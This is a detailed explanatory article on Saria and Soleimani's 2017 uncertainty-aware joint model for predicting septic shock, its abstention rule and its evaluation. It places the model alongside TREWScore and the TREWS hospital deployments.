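# Suchi Saria and Hossein Soleimani on uncertainty-aware event prediction and treatment-response models

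## Gaps in hospital records and the problem of false alerts

Hospitals store heart rates, blood pressures and laboratory results in electronic health records, and many use software that monitors those records and warns staff when a patient seems to be heading for a crisis. Statisticians call this event prediction. A related task, treatment-response modelling, estimates how a patient's measurements will change under a given treatment. Both rely on data that are noisy and full of gaps. An uncertainty-aware model gives an estimate and a measure of how uncertain the gaps make it.

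Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Hossein Soleimani, then a postdoctoral fellow in her laboratory, published an event-prediction model and a treatment-response model in 2017. *Scalable Joint Models for Reliable Uncertainty-Aware Event Prediction* (Soleimani, Hensman and Saria, 2017) presents a model that forecasts septic shock and can withhold a prediction when its risk estimate is too uncertain. James Hensman, then at Lancaster University, worked on approximate inference, the methods that make such models fast enough to use. *Treatment-Response Models for Counterfactual Reasoning with Continuous-time, Continuous-valued Interventions* (Soleimani, Subbaswamy and Saria, 2017) presents a model that estimates how patients respond to treatments such as dialysis, whose dose can vary from hour to hour. Adarsh Subbaswamy, also at Johns Hopkins, was equal first author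 with Soleimani. By 2022 Soleimani had moved to Health Informatics at the University of California, San Francisco. Saria remains on the Johns Hopkins faculty and is founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which makes a sepsis monitor, according to the page for the NEJM AI podcast interview *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*.

### Why the gaps carry information

A bedside monitor records heart rate continuously, but a creatinine level is recorded only if somebody orders a blood test. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are failing. Clinicians order tests when they are worried. In the event paper, Soleimani and colleagues give the example of a blood cell count that suggests deterioration. The clinician repeats the test more often, so the measurements cluster when the patient looks ill. Different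 worries prompt different tests, so the gaps in one signal rarely line up with the gaps in another. This irregular sampling means that the timing of a measurement provides information about the patient even without its value.

Hospitals also differ in how much they measure. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) compared intensive care records from Utrecht and Boston on 22 numerical variables. More than 85% of the Utrecht patients had at least one measurement of every variable, while about half the Boston patients had at least one measurement of most variables. Utrecht also recorded vital signs more often, though laboratory results arrived at similar intervals in both places.

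Much prediction software needs a complete table, with one value per signal per time step, and imputation fills in the missing entries. The simplest version copies the last observation forward. Other versions insert an average or a value predicted by regression from the other columns. In the tutorial *Machine Learning and Counterfactual Reasoning for "Personalized" Decision-Making in Healthcare*, a slide by Saria and Soleimani titled "Imputation is not a solution" shows scattered lung measurements from 25 patients.

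Suppose two patients each have a last recorded creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl, a normal level, but one was tested two hours ago and the other two days ago. Copying the last value forward puts 1.0 in the current row for both, and a predictor that reads only that row cannot distinguish the recent result from the old one. For the patient tested two hours ago, 1.0 is probably still accurate. The other patient's kidneys may have begun to fail yesterday, in which case the predictor computes a low risk from an outdated number and misses the deterioration. If the two-day-old value were instead 3.0 and treatment had since brought the level down, the same procedure would produce a false alert.

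Soleimani and colleagues expect both mistakes to concentrate where measurements are sparse, because the predictor gives a poorly supported value the same weight as a well supported one. They object mainly to methods that fill each gap with a single number. Multiple imputation preserves the spread by filling each gap several times with different plausible values, but they criticize it on practical grounds, saying it works poorly with many signals and many irregular observations. The example also leaves out the possibility that nobody repeated the test for two days because the patient looked well, which would make the old value safer to rely on than its age suggests.

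### TREWScore and the cost of a false alert

The event model was meant to improve on methods that included the laboratory's own earlier warning score. Katharine Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria built that score from the records of 16,234 intensive care patients in Boston and described it in *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock* (2015). Sepsis is the body's extreme reaction to infection. In septic shock, its deadliest form, blood pressure stays low even after the patient has received fluids. In these records, 39.3% of the patients who reached that stage died.

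TREWScore first turns raw measurements into features, such as systolic blood pressure or the ratio of blood urea nitrogen (another waste product) to creatinine. A regression model then weights the features and combines them into a risk score. The learning algorithm started from 54 candidate features, and the finished score uses 27. In the event paper, Soleimani and colleagues cite TREWScore as an example of the approach that imputes missing values and passes on only a single estimate of each feature, so any uncertainty about the feature is lost.

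The score still did better than a routine screening protocol that hospitals were using. Among validation patients whose outcome was known, it flagged 85% of those who later went into septic shock, at a median of 28.2 hours before onset, and wrongly flagged 33% of those who never did. The protocol flagged 74% and wrongly flagged 36%.

In head counts, those percentages mean that the score correctly flagged roughly 387 of the 455 patients in the validation set who developed shock, and wrongly flagged about 843 of the 2,556 who did not. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was therefore about 31%. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics specialist at Stanford University, gave a similar estimate in PBS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Spot Hospitals’ Silent Killer*, saying that about two alarms in three would be false. Chen added that some of the correct alarms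 might only tell doctors what they already knew, since the training data came from intensive care patients, who are watched most closely.

One evaluation can take 30 to 40 minutes of a caregiver's time, according to the event paper, which cites no source for the figure. If the figure is right and each flagged patient gets one evaluation, the 843 false alerts would waste between 420 and 560 hours, or a little over an hour for every patient correctly found. An hour of work is a small loss compared with a death from septic shock. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which mortality rose by 7.6% with each hour that treatment was delayed after blood pressure fell.

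The larger harm from false alerts is that staff begin to ignore true alerts too, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Peter Pronovost, a patient-safety physician and co-author of the TREWScore paper, told PBS that staff will ignore an alarm system that keeps "crying wolf". Henry and colleagues had already warned in 2015 that hospitals should study alarm fatigue before deploying a tool like theirs.

Saria makes the same case in the PBS article, arguing that cutting false alerts further is crucial if hospitals are to adopt such tools: "Doctors are busy people, and their every moment is valuable." The technical remedy Saria describes there is to estimate the uncertainty in each part of the system and carry it through to the result. When the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Bayesian Health's monitor in May 2026, Saria named missed cases and alert fatigue among the risks that the company had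 evaluated with the agency, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). James Leo, a physician executive at MemorialCare, a health system that uses the product, said in the same article that fewer alerts were helping to restore clinicians' trust. This is a customer's impression, but it is consistent with Pronovost's warning.

Uneven records also make it hard to use a score at another hospital. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues tried to bring TREWScore to Utrecht and found 31 of the 54 candidate features readily available. They would have had to construct most of the others, and could not reproduce one of them. They decided not to validate the score or prepare it for use, citing the difference in measurement frequency as one reason.

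### Survival, hazard and event probability

TREWScore and the 2017 event model both come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens. Call the time of the event T. The survival function is the probability that a patient is still free of the event at time t:

S(t) = Pr(T ≥ t)

It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard is the instantaneous rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it:

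λ(t) = −(d/dt) log S(t)

A hazard of 0.02 per hour means that about 2% of the patients still free of shock will enter it within the next hour. TREWScore calculates the hazard by multiplying a shared baseline rate by the exponential of a weighted sum of the patient's features, so an error in an imputed value multiplies the estimated hazard. For instance, if creatinine had a weight of 0.5 per unit, an imputed value 2 units too low would understate the hazard by a factor of about 2.7.

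Clinicians need a probability over a stated period, say the next 12 hours. For a patient who has reached time t without the event, the probability that it happens within the following Δ hours is

H = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(s) ds), with the integral running from t to t + Δ

With a constant hazard of 0.02 per hour and a horizon of 12 hours, the integral is 0.24 and H is about 21%. If the hazard doubles, H rises to 38%, slightly less than double, because a patient can enter shock for the first time only once.

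### Events that treatment hides

A model learns the hazard from the times at which past patients had the event, but treatment often obscures those times. Suppose a patient with severe sepsis receives fluids and never goes into shock. The fluids may have prevented it, or it may not have happened anyway. The record shows only that shock had not happened by the time of treatment, and statisticians call such a case right-censored. Another patient receives fluids and still goes into shock, though the fluids may have delayed it. Without treatment, this patient's shock would have begun sometime between the treatment and the observed onset, so the case is interval-censored.

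Counting the treated patient who stayed well as a negative would train the model to treat the warning signs as harmless. Survival analysis avoids this by using only what the record shows about each patient. When the onset time T is known, the patient contributes λ(T)S(T) to the likelihood, the quantity that training maximises. A right-censored patient contributes S(a), the probability of being free of shock at treatment time a. An interval-censored patient contributes S(a) − S(b), the probability that onset fell between treatment and the observed shock at time b.

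TREWScore allowed for uncertainty about when shock would have begun. Henry and colleagues made 100 copies of the training data, drew a different plausible onset time for each interval-censored patient in each copy, and averaged the resulting models. The measurements used to compute the score were the same in every copy.

### Missing at random, and curves with a margin of error

Any method that fills or bridges gaps rests on an assumption about why the gaps are there. Both 2017 papers work with the one known as missing at random:

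Pr(value missing | all data, recorded or not) = Pr(value missing | recorded data)

Data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a strong pattern. If a clinician repeats a blood count because the last one looked bad, the assumption holds, because the last count is in the record. It may fail when a nurse orders a test because the patient's skin has turned grey but doesn't write that down. In a more obvious example from Saria and Soleimani, staff ignore readings above some threshold and never enter them, which violates a closely related condition.

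If the assumption holds, a model can estimate the signals from the recorded values alone, without modeling why the other values are missing. The event model takes this approach, so it loses any information in the fact that somebody was worried enough to order a test. Researchers cannot check the assumption from the recorded data alone, because they would need the missing values.

In place of imputation, both papers use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. In symbols,

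f(t) ~ GP(m(t), k(t, t′))

where m(t) is the expected level at time t, and k(t, t′), the kernel, sets how closely the values at two times move together. The defining property is that the values at any finite set of times follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Given some measurements, standard formulas return a best estimate and a margin of error for every other moment, however uneven the spacing.

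The two creatinine values now produce estimates with very different uncertainty. Suppose the kernel makes the correlation between two readings decay as exp(−gap/24 hours), and ignore laboratory error. After two hours the correlation is 0.92, so the best estimate of the current level stays near the measured one, with a standard deviation 39% as large as it would be without any test. After two days the correlation is 0.14, the estimate has moved most of the way back to the patient's expected level, and the standard deviation is 99% of its untested size. The two-day-old result therefore adds almost no information about the current level. It would add more under a kernel whose correlation decays more slowly, and the models learn the rate of decay from data.

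### Two kinds of 50% risk

An uncertain creatinine curve makes the risk estimate uncertain too, because each plausible curve implies its own hazard and its own value of H. Together, those values form a distribution. Two patients can both have an average H of 50%, but nearly all the plausible values lie between 45% and 55% for the one with dense, recent measurements, while they run from 5% to 95% for the one with a few old measurements. Software that reports only the average shows the same number for both.

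A clinician who must act immediately and cares only about the average harm from mistakes can treat a well-established 50% and a guess of 50% alike, since the chance of shock is one half in either case. The difference matters when the clinician can wait. Another blood test would barely change the well-established 50%, but it could move the guess to 10% or 90% and settle what to do. The event model keeps the spread of plausible probabilities by fitting the measurements and the event times together, and it can abstain when that spread is too wide to justify a prediction.

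## How the event model estimates risk and decides whether to alert

The event model is a joint model with two parts that Soleimani and colleagues fit together. One part estimates a curve, with a margin of error, for each of ten signals, including heart rate, systolic blood pressure, creatinine and white blood cell count. The other part converts those curves into a hazard (the instantaneous rate at which patients enter shock) and then into H, the probability that shock begins within a chosen number of hours. A decision rule then uses the plausible values of H and the penalty for each kind of mistake to determine whether the system alerts, predicts no shock or abstains.

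### How one signal informs another

The model treats each reading as a weighted sum of three curves plus noise. For signal d at time t,

y_d(t) = w_d1 g_1(t) + w_d2 g_2(t) + κ_d v_d(t) + ε_d(t)

The curves g_1 and g_2 are latent. No instrument measures them, so the model infers them from the readings. All ten signals share these two curves. The curve v_d is specific to signal d, and ε_d is measurement noise. The weights w and κ set how much each curve contributes, and they differ from patient to patient.

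Every curve is a Gaussian process, whose kernel sets how fast an old reading loses relevance. Soleimani and colleagues intend one shared curve to capture short-term changes and the other to capture long-term trends. At the start of training, the correlation between two points on the short-term curve falls to 37% when they are about 3.3 hours apart. On the long-term curve, it falls to 37% at about 4 hours apart in a one-day record and 21 hours in a five-day record. Training then adjusts these rates.

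Because the signals share curves, readings of one can sharpen the estimate of another. Failing kidneys raise both creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, so their weights on the shared curves should be similar. A new urea result shifts those curves and narrows their margin of error, which also changes the creatinine estimate. Suppose the shared curves account for 81% of the variance in creatinine. If other signals determined those curves exactly, the standard deviation of the creatinine estimate would fall to 44% of its original size without a new creatinine test. If the shared curves accounted for only 25% of the variance, it would fall only to 87%.

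The fitted weights are consistent with this account. For heart rate, which monitors record often, the weights on the shared curves were typically about twice the weight on the signal's own curve. For the white cell count, which needs a blood test, they were typically 281 times as large. But the ratio varied greatly between patients, and a separate curve may simply do little to improve the fit when a signal has only a handful of readings.

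The noise follows a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Suppose a loose sensor produces a reading six units of scale away from the true curve. Under Gaussian noise, that reading is about 66 million times less likely than one on the curve, so the fitted curve would bend sharply toward it. Under the t-distribution, it is only 169 times less likely, so the fitted curve can stay far from it.

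### From curves to a distribution of H

For a patient who has reached time t without shock, the hazard at a later time s is

λ(s; t) = exp(b + a(s − t) + γ·x + f̄(t))

Here b sets the baseline and a lets the hazard drift as the forecast reaches further ahead. The term γ·x covers facts that the record gives directly, such as diabetes or the time since the first antibiotics. The signals enter through f̄(t), a weighted sum of each signal's average over its history:

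f̄(t) = Σ_d α_d ∫ ρ(t′) f_d(t′) dt′, with ρ(t′) proportional to exp(−c(t − t′))

In this formula f_d is signal d without its noise, and the integral runs from admission to the present. The weights ρ add up to 1 and decline with a value's age at a rate c that the model learns. If c were 0.1 per hour, a value from seven hours ago would count about half as much as the current one. The hazard could instead depend on the signals at each future moment, but that would require forecasting them 12 to 48 hours ahead, which Soleimani and colleagues considered too difficult.

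A weighted average of a Gaussian process over time is itself a Gaussian random variable. Its mean is the weighted average of the best-estimate curve, and its variance is

∫∫ ρ(t′) K(t′, t″) ρ(t″) dt′ dt″

where K(t′, t″) is the covariance between the curve's values at two moments. A recent gap in the record leaves those values uncertain, which raises the variance. The log hazard is therefore Gaussian too, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ that the model can calculate directly.

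For a horizon of Δ hours, the event probability is

H = 1 − exp(−λ(t; t) (e^(aΔ) − 1)/a)

When a is 0 the hazard is constant and the fraction becomes simply Δ. H always rises with the hazard, so the 90th percentile of the log hazard gives the 90th percentile of H. In general, the q-quantile of H is

h(q) = 1 − exp(−exp(m + z_q σ) (e^(aΔ) − 1)/a)

where z_q is the matching quantile of a standard Gaussian, 1.28 for q = 0.9. The system can thus calculate an interval for H without simulating thousands of possible curves.

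Training scores the model at several moments in each patient's stay, using only the measurements available by then. This favours signals that give early warning from an incomplete record. At each moment, the objective averages the log-likelihood of the event time over the plausible curves, whereas a two-stage method would choose one best curve and treat it as exact.

### Keeping the computation affordable

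Exact Gaussian process calculations require inverting a matrix with one row per reading, and the computation time grows with the cube of the number of rows. Some patients in the hospital data had as many as 2,500 readings of a single signal. Earlier joint models had handled one to three signals with 10 to 50 readings each.

Soleimani and colleagues use sparse variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution over curves with a simpler one that comes as close as possible. The model summarises each latent curve by its values at M inducing points, spaced evenly over the patient's record, and fits a Gaussian distribution to those values. It does so by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

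E[log p(readings | curves)] + E[log p(event time | curves)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The last term measures how far the fitted distribution q strays from the original Gaussian process p. With R shared curves, D signals and N readings per signal, the work is proportional to

(R + D)(M³ + NM²)

For a fixed M, the work grows linearly with both N and D. With the experiments' settings of M = 20 and R = 2, ten signals of 2,500 readings each require about 12 million units of work, compared with about 16 trillion for the exact method. These figures ignore constant factors and repeated optimisation steps, but including them would not close the gap. Fitting one patient's curves took about three seconds on a four-core machine.

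The approximation also loses detail because twenty points spread over five days are about six hours apart, too far apart to follow every change in a curve whose correlation fades in three or four hours. The method treats the latent curves as independent given the data, but a reading constrains only their weighted sum, so a high value could come from any of them. Ignoring that ambiguity tends to make the margin of error around each curve too narrow.

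### Deriving the alert rule

The decision rule starts from three costs: a false positive, a false negative and an abstention. Only their relative sizes matter, so Soleimani and colleagues divide by the cost of a false negative:

L1 = cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

L2 = cost of an abstention / cost of a false negative

If H were known exactly, predicting no shock would have an expected loss of H, the chance of missing a case. An alert would have an expected loss of L1(1 − H), and abstaining would have a loss of L2.

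Since H is uncertain, the first two costs are uncertain as well. The rule judges each action by a high quantile q of its cost, a level that the cost stays below with probability q. Predicting no shock is most costly when H is high, and alerting is most costly when H is low. The three quantities to compare are therefore

- predict no shock: h(q)
- alert: L1(1 − h(1−q))
- abstain: L2

The system takes the action with the smallest value. The two quantiles of H mark out an interval containing a share 2q − 1 of its plausible values, or 80% when q = 0.9. (The paper misprints this share as 1 − 2q.)

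The width of that interval is c_q = h(q) − h(1−q). Abstaining has the lowest loss only if h(q) is above L2 and h(1−q) is below 1 − L2/L1. Both conditions can hold only when c_q exceeds L2(1 + L1)/L1 − 1, so the rule has two cases.

If the interval is at least that wide, the system predicts no shock when the whole interval lies at or below L2, alerts when the whole interval lies at or above 1 − L2/L1, and otherwise abstains. With a narrower interval, it never abstains. It alerts when h(q) + L1 h(1−q) is at least L1 and otherwise predicts no shock.

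### The contrast with Chow's rule

The idea of letting a classifier abstain goes back to C. K. Chow, who published a rule for character recognition in 1957. As Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate it, the optimal rule rejects a case when the probability of the likeliest class falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. In the notation above, with a single estimate h₀ in place of an interval, the system abstains when

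L2 < h₀ < 1 − L2/L1

This zone is the same for every patient. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention cost of 0.2 with equal error costs. The rule then abstains when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and its decision doesn't depend on whether a probability above 0.8 is really 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact. In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that the rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data. They also note that a single threshold assumes confidence scores are equally reliable everywhere. A hospital with uneven records cannot expect that. To make Chow's rule abstain on one poorly measured patient with an estimate of 70%, the hospital would have to widen the abstention zone for everyone,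 and the system would then also abstain on well-measured patients at 70%.

The rule of Soleimani and colleagues widens the zone only for the uncertain patient. Measured on the scale of h(q), its abstention zone has length

max(0, 1 + c_q − L2(1 + L1)/L1)

so once the zone exists, each extra point of uncertainty adds a point to its length. The rule can even abstain when Chow's never would. With equal error costs, Chow's rule has no use for an abstention that costs more than 0.5, because guessing is cheaper on average. Under the quantile rule, a wide interval can push the pessimistic cost of both predictions above 0.5, and abstaining at a cost of 0.6 may still be cheapest.

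### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper's experiments. Two patients each have an estimated hazard of 0.1 per hour, constant over the next 12 hours, so the point estimate of H is 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 0.70. One patient's measurements are frequent and recent, so the log hazard has a standard deviation of 0.2. The other patient's are sparse and old, so the standard deviation is 1.0. The example uses q = 0.9, L1 = 1 and L2 = 0.4.

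| | Well-measured patient | Poorly measured patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of log hazard | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 80% interval for H | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| Pessimistic cost of predicting no shock | 0.788 | 0.987 |
| Pessimistic cost of an alert | 0.395 | 0.717 |
| Cost of abstaining | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Decision | Alert | Abstain |

With these costs, the system alerts only if the whole interval lies at or above 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The well-measured patient's interval just meets this condition, and the system would have abstained if the standard deviation had been above about 0.21. Chow's rule compares only the point estimate of 0.70 with the same threshold, so it alerts in both cases.

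Whether the system alerts depends heavily on the penalties for errors and for abstaining. Setting L1 to 1 treats a false alert as being as harmful as a missed case of septic shock, which few clinicians would accept. If a missed case were ten times worse (L1 = 0.1) and the penalty for abstaining were 0.08, the alert threshold would fall to 0.2 and the system would alert for both patients. Soleimani and colleagues say that experts should in principle supply L1, L2 and q. In their experiments they instead searched for combinations of the three that performed well, so those values may not reflect anyone's judgement of harm.

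The quantile rule also differs from standard decision analysis, which chooses the action with the lowest average cost. For the poorly measured patient, H averages about 0.66, so an alert has an average cost of 0.34, compared with 0.40 for abstaining. A rule based on averages would therefore alert. The quantile rule abstains, despite the higher average cost, to avoid the pessimistic 0.717.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show that uncertainty can matter even in the standard analysis. In their example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were at least 5%. A model with fixed parameters estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the mean of the full uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, which reverses the decision. The spread matters in that analysis only because it moves the mean. But they agree that very wide intervals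 can justify setting aside a model's prediction and seeking better information.

The extra caution is most useful when another measurement is on its way. The rule accounts for this only crudely, because L2 is the same whether a blood result is due in twenty minutes or nobody has ordered one. The rule also doesn't request tests, so if the system silently abstains on a patient whose risk is probably around two in three, the usefulness of waiting depends on whether staff happen to measure something.

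### What the interval covers and omits

The interval for H accounts for uncertainty about the patient's signals but not about the model itself, because Soleimani and colleagues use point estimates for the hazard weights, the baseline and the kernel settings and treat them as exact. The omitted uncertainty can be large. When Riley and colleagues built a model of death after a heart attack from only 500 patients, one person's estimated risk was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58% once they allowed for uncertainty in the model.

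The weights that link each signal to the shared curves are also point estimates, and the model fits them separately for each patient. A patient in the study could have as few as two white cell counts. Two readings are very little data for estimating three weights and a noise level, yet the interval is calculated as if the fitted values were certain. The interval may therefore be too narrow for the sparsely measured patients whom the abstention rule is supposed to protect.

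The form of the hazard can also be wrong. Each signal enters through a linear term, which Soleimani and colleagues chose because clinicians can interpret it. Sepsis can come with an unusually high or unusually low white cell count, but a linear term can raise the hazard in only one of those directions. More readings would narrow the interval without correcting this error. Soleimani and colleagues note that non-linear terms could fit into the framework.

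Saria later worked on part of this problem with Peter Schulam, also at Johns Hopkins. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same population. The method simulates new training sets by resampling the original, repeating some cases and leaving others out. For each simulated set, it approximates how the model's parameters would change, without retraining, and recalculates the prediction. If the results vary widely, the method treats the prediction as unreliable. The variation tends to be larger where the training data contain few similar cases or the model fitted similar cases badly.

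A move to another hospital is harder to allow for, because the new patients may differ from the training population. Schulam and Saria point out that low average error on held-out data gives no assurance when the population changes. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably tell the outcomes apart, from novelty rejection, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. The event model has no novelty check. If a new hospital recorded vital signs more often than the training hospital did, the model's intervals would tend to be narrower there and it would abstain less often, even if nobody had confirmed that the learned weights suited the new patients.

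The interval also depends on the missing-at-random assumption, which fails if staff order tests because of something they saw at the bedside and never recorded. Over many patients, such tests would make the recorded values more abnormal on average than the unmeasured ones. The model's estimates between measurements would then be biased in the same direction, and the interval would not widen to reflect that bias.

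## The septic shock test and the evidence from hospital alerts

Soleimani and colleagues tested the event model on MIMIC-II, a public database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 3,151 patients who had at least two readings of each of the ten signals. They trained the model on 2,363 of them and tested it on the other 788, of whom 101 went into septic shock.

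Of the 287 training patients who went into shock, 166 had first received treatment for sepsis, which may have delayed the onset, so Soleimani and colleagues recorded these cases as interval-censored. The other 121 had an exact onset time. They recorded another 113 patients, who received treatment and never went into shock, as right-censored.

The model made five equally spaced predictions over two days for each test patient. This period ended 15 minutes before onset for patients who went into shock, and 15 minutes before censoring or the end of the hospital stay for the others.

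Soleimani and colleagues compared the event model with five alternatives. Two fitted curves to the signals, one with Gaussian processes and the other with splines (smooth curves built from polynomial pieces), and passed only the best estimates to a survival model. The other three were classifiers: a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. They averaged the previous 40 hours of readings into four-hour blocks and filled the empty blocks by regression. All five alternatives produced a single estimate of risk and used the version of the decision rule that ignores uncertainty.

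| Method | Area under the curve | True positive rate at a 20% false positive rate | Best true positive rate with positive predictive value above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event model | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process, two stages | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Splines, two stages | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
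| Recurrent neural network | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

The area under the curve measures how well a method ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The event model leads modestly on this measure, but its lead is larger in the range where a hospital would want to operate. If all five predictions for each shock patient count as positives, the test contained 505 positives and 3,435 negatives. At a 20% false positive rate, every method would raise about 687 false alerts, but the event model would also raise about 379 correct ones, compared with 313 for the best alternatives.

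An abstention before a real event counted as a miss, so a method could not improve its score by skipping difficult cases. An abstention on a patient who stayed well counted the same as a correct prediction of no shock. All the measures in the table therefore treat abstaining the same as predicting no shock. They can show whether uncertainty helps a system choose when to alert, but they can't show whether clinicians benefit from being told that the system is unsure.

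### Where the gain came from

The two-stage Gaussian process method is the closest comparison because it uses similar curves and a similar hazard. Unlike the event model, it fits the curves and the event times separately and does not use the uncertainty when making a decision. Soleimani and colleagues did not test a version of the joint model that used only its average H, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from joint training and how much from the decision rule.

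The event model outperformed the other methods at every abstention rate the researchers compared, including zero, so abstention alone cannot explain the gain. Uncertainty may still have helped when no method could abstain, because the rule uses both ends of the interval for H even then.

The event model may also have used more information than the three classifiers. Its hazard included the time since the first antibiotics, the time since organ failure, and whether the patient had diabetes, chronic liver disease or chronic heart failure. Soleimani and colleagues list only the ten signals as inputs to the classifiers.

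The antibiotics variable is also a problem because clinicians usually already suspect an infection when a patient is on antibiotics. A predictor can score well by detecting that suspicion without telling the clinician anything new. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Soleimani and colleagues did not report a similar breakdown for their model.

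### How the design affects the result

The patient data for TREWScore, the laboratory's earlier score, included 2,291 cases of septic shock. The event model's training and test sets together contain 388 of those cases, or 17%. Soleimani and colleagues explain that they required at least two readings per signal, which their own model did not need, because several of the alternatives perform badly on signals with few or no readings. This was fair to the alternatives, but it excluded the patients for whom an uncertainty estimate should matter most. The event model's advantage might have been larger with those patients included, or its intervals might have been unreliable for them. The requirement also applied to two arterial blood measurements, so it favoured patients whom staff were already monitoring closely.

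The timing of the predictions probably made the task easier. Many patients who never went into shock were assessed during their last two days in hospital, when those who were recovering would have looked well. A live system has to assess patients throughout their stay, before anyone knows when the stay will end or when shock will begin. A three-week stay gives it far more opportunities for a false alert than the five in this test.

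At each level of positive predictive value, Soleimani and colleagues searched over the costs and q and recorded the best true positive rate they found. They do not describe choosing the settings on separate data, and a hospital would have to fix its settings in advance. The search also gave the event model an advantage, because that model had q to adjust as well as the costs.

The reported standard errors look too small. Soleimani and colleagues give 0.005 for the event model's area under the curve, based on ten random resamples of the test set. A standard formula gives about 0.025 for 101 patients with shock and 687 without. It would give 0.011 even if all 3,940 predictions were independent, which they are not. Soleimani and colleagues tested every method on the same patients, so the differences between methods are more certain than the individual scores. But a gap of 0.04 in the area under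 the curve is still weaker evidence than the reported errors imply.

The test also did not measure calibration, meaning whether shock occurs in about 30% of the cases to which the model assigns a 30% probability. Soleimani and colleagues set the horizon at 12 hours but note that a different horizon would not change any of their results, because it would not change how the model ranks patients. A model can rank patients well even if all its probabilities are too high. The researchers also did not report how often the intervals around the signals contained readings the model had not seen. The abstention rule depends on the width of those intervals, so this is the most important missing result for anyone who wants to use the rule.

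### TREWS in five hospitals

Johns Hopkins later deployed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) in five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C. It warns of sepsis in general, not only septic shock. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters (visits or admissions) and flagged 31,591, including 82% of the 9,805 that the researchers later classified as sepsis. About a quarter of the flagged encounters were sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, whereas studies of earlier systems typically found response rates of 6% to 45%.

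Clinicians were about 6% less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This fits the concern about alarm fatigue, though the effect is small.

Roy Adams and colleagues, including Soleimani and Saria, published the outcome study in 2022. It covered 590,736 encounters, of which 7.1% had an alert. The main analysis followed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert appeared. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%).

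Nobody randomised which alerts clinicians confirmed. In the adoption study, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians more often dismissed alerts about septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms or who were severely ill overall. If sicker patients were more common among the unconfirmed alerts, confirmation would appear to save lives even if it did nothing. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity and symptoms, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) raises the same concern. Every patient Adams and colleagues compared had an alert, so their study also does not show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

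It is not clear how much of the 2017 event model TREWS uses. Henry and colleagues cite the event-model paper for the way TREWS handles missing data. For "suppressing untrustworthy alerts", they cite Schulam and Saria's method, which estimates how much a prediction depends on the particular training sample. They also thank Soleimani for work on early versions of the system. They do not disclose whether TREWS calculates an interval for H, whether it applies the 2017 abstention rule or how often it suppresses an alert. They report that each hospital's alert threshold was set to catch 80% of past sepsis cases, a simpler approach than weighing false alerts, missed cases and abstentions against each other. The mortality result is therefore evidence about TREWS as a whole, including its staff training and its place in the hospital's routine, rather than a test of the 2017 method.

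Clinicians using TREWS see estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, along with the measurements that contributed to the alert. No margin of error appears in the published descriptions of the screen. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that a clinician can confirm an alert, dismiss it or pause it until more information arrives.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at a hospital where the developers had delayed TREWS alerts until patients showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because staff wanted something they could verify. They think this delay probably helped clinicians trust the system. It also reduced the early warning that the event model was designed to provide.

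### The 2026 clearance

The FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on April 30, 2026. According to the disclosures in the TREWS adoption study, Saria owns equity in Bayesian Health, and she, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with the company.

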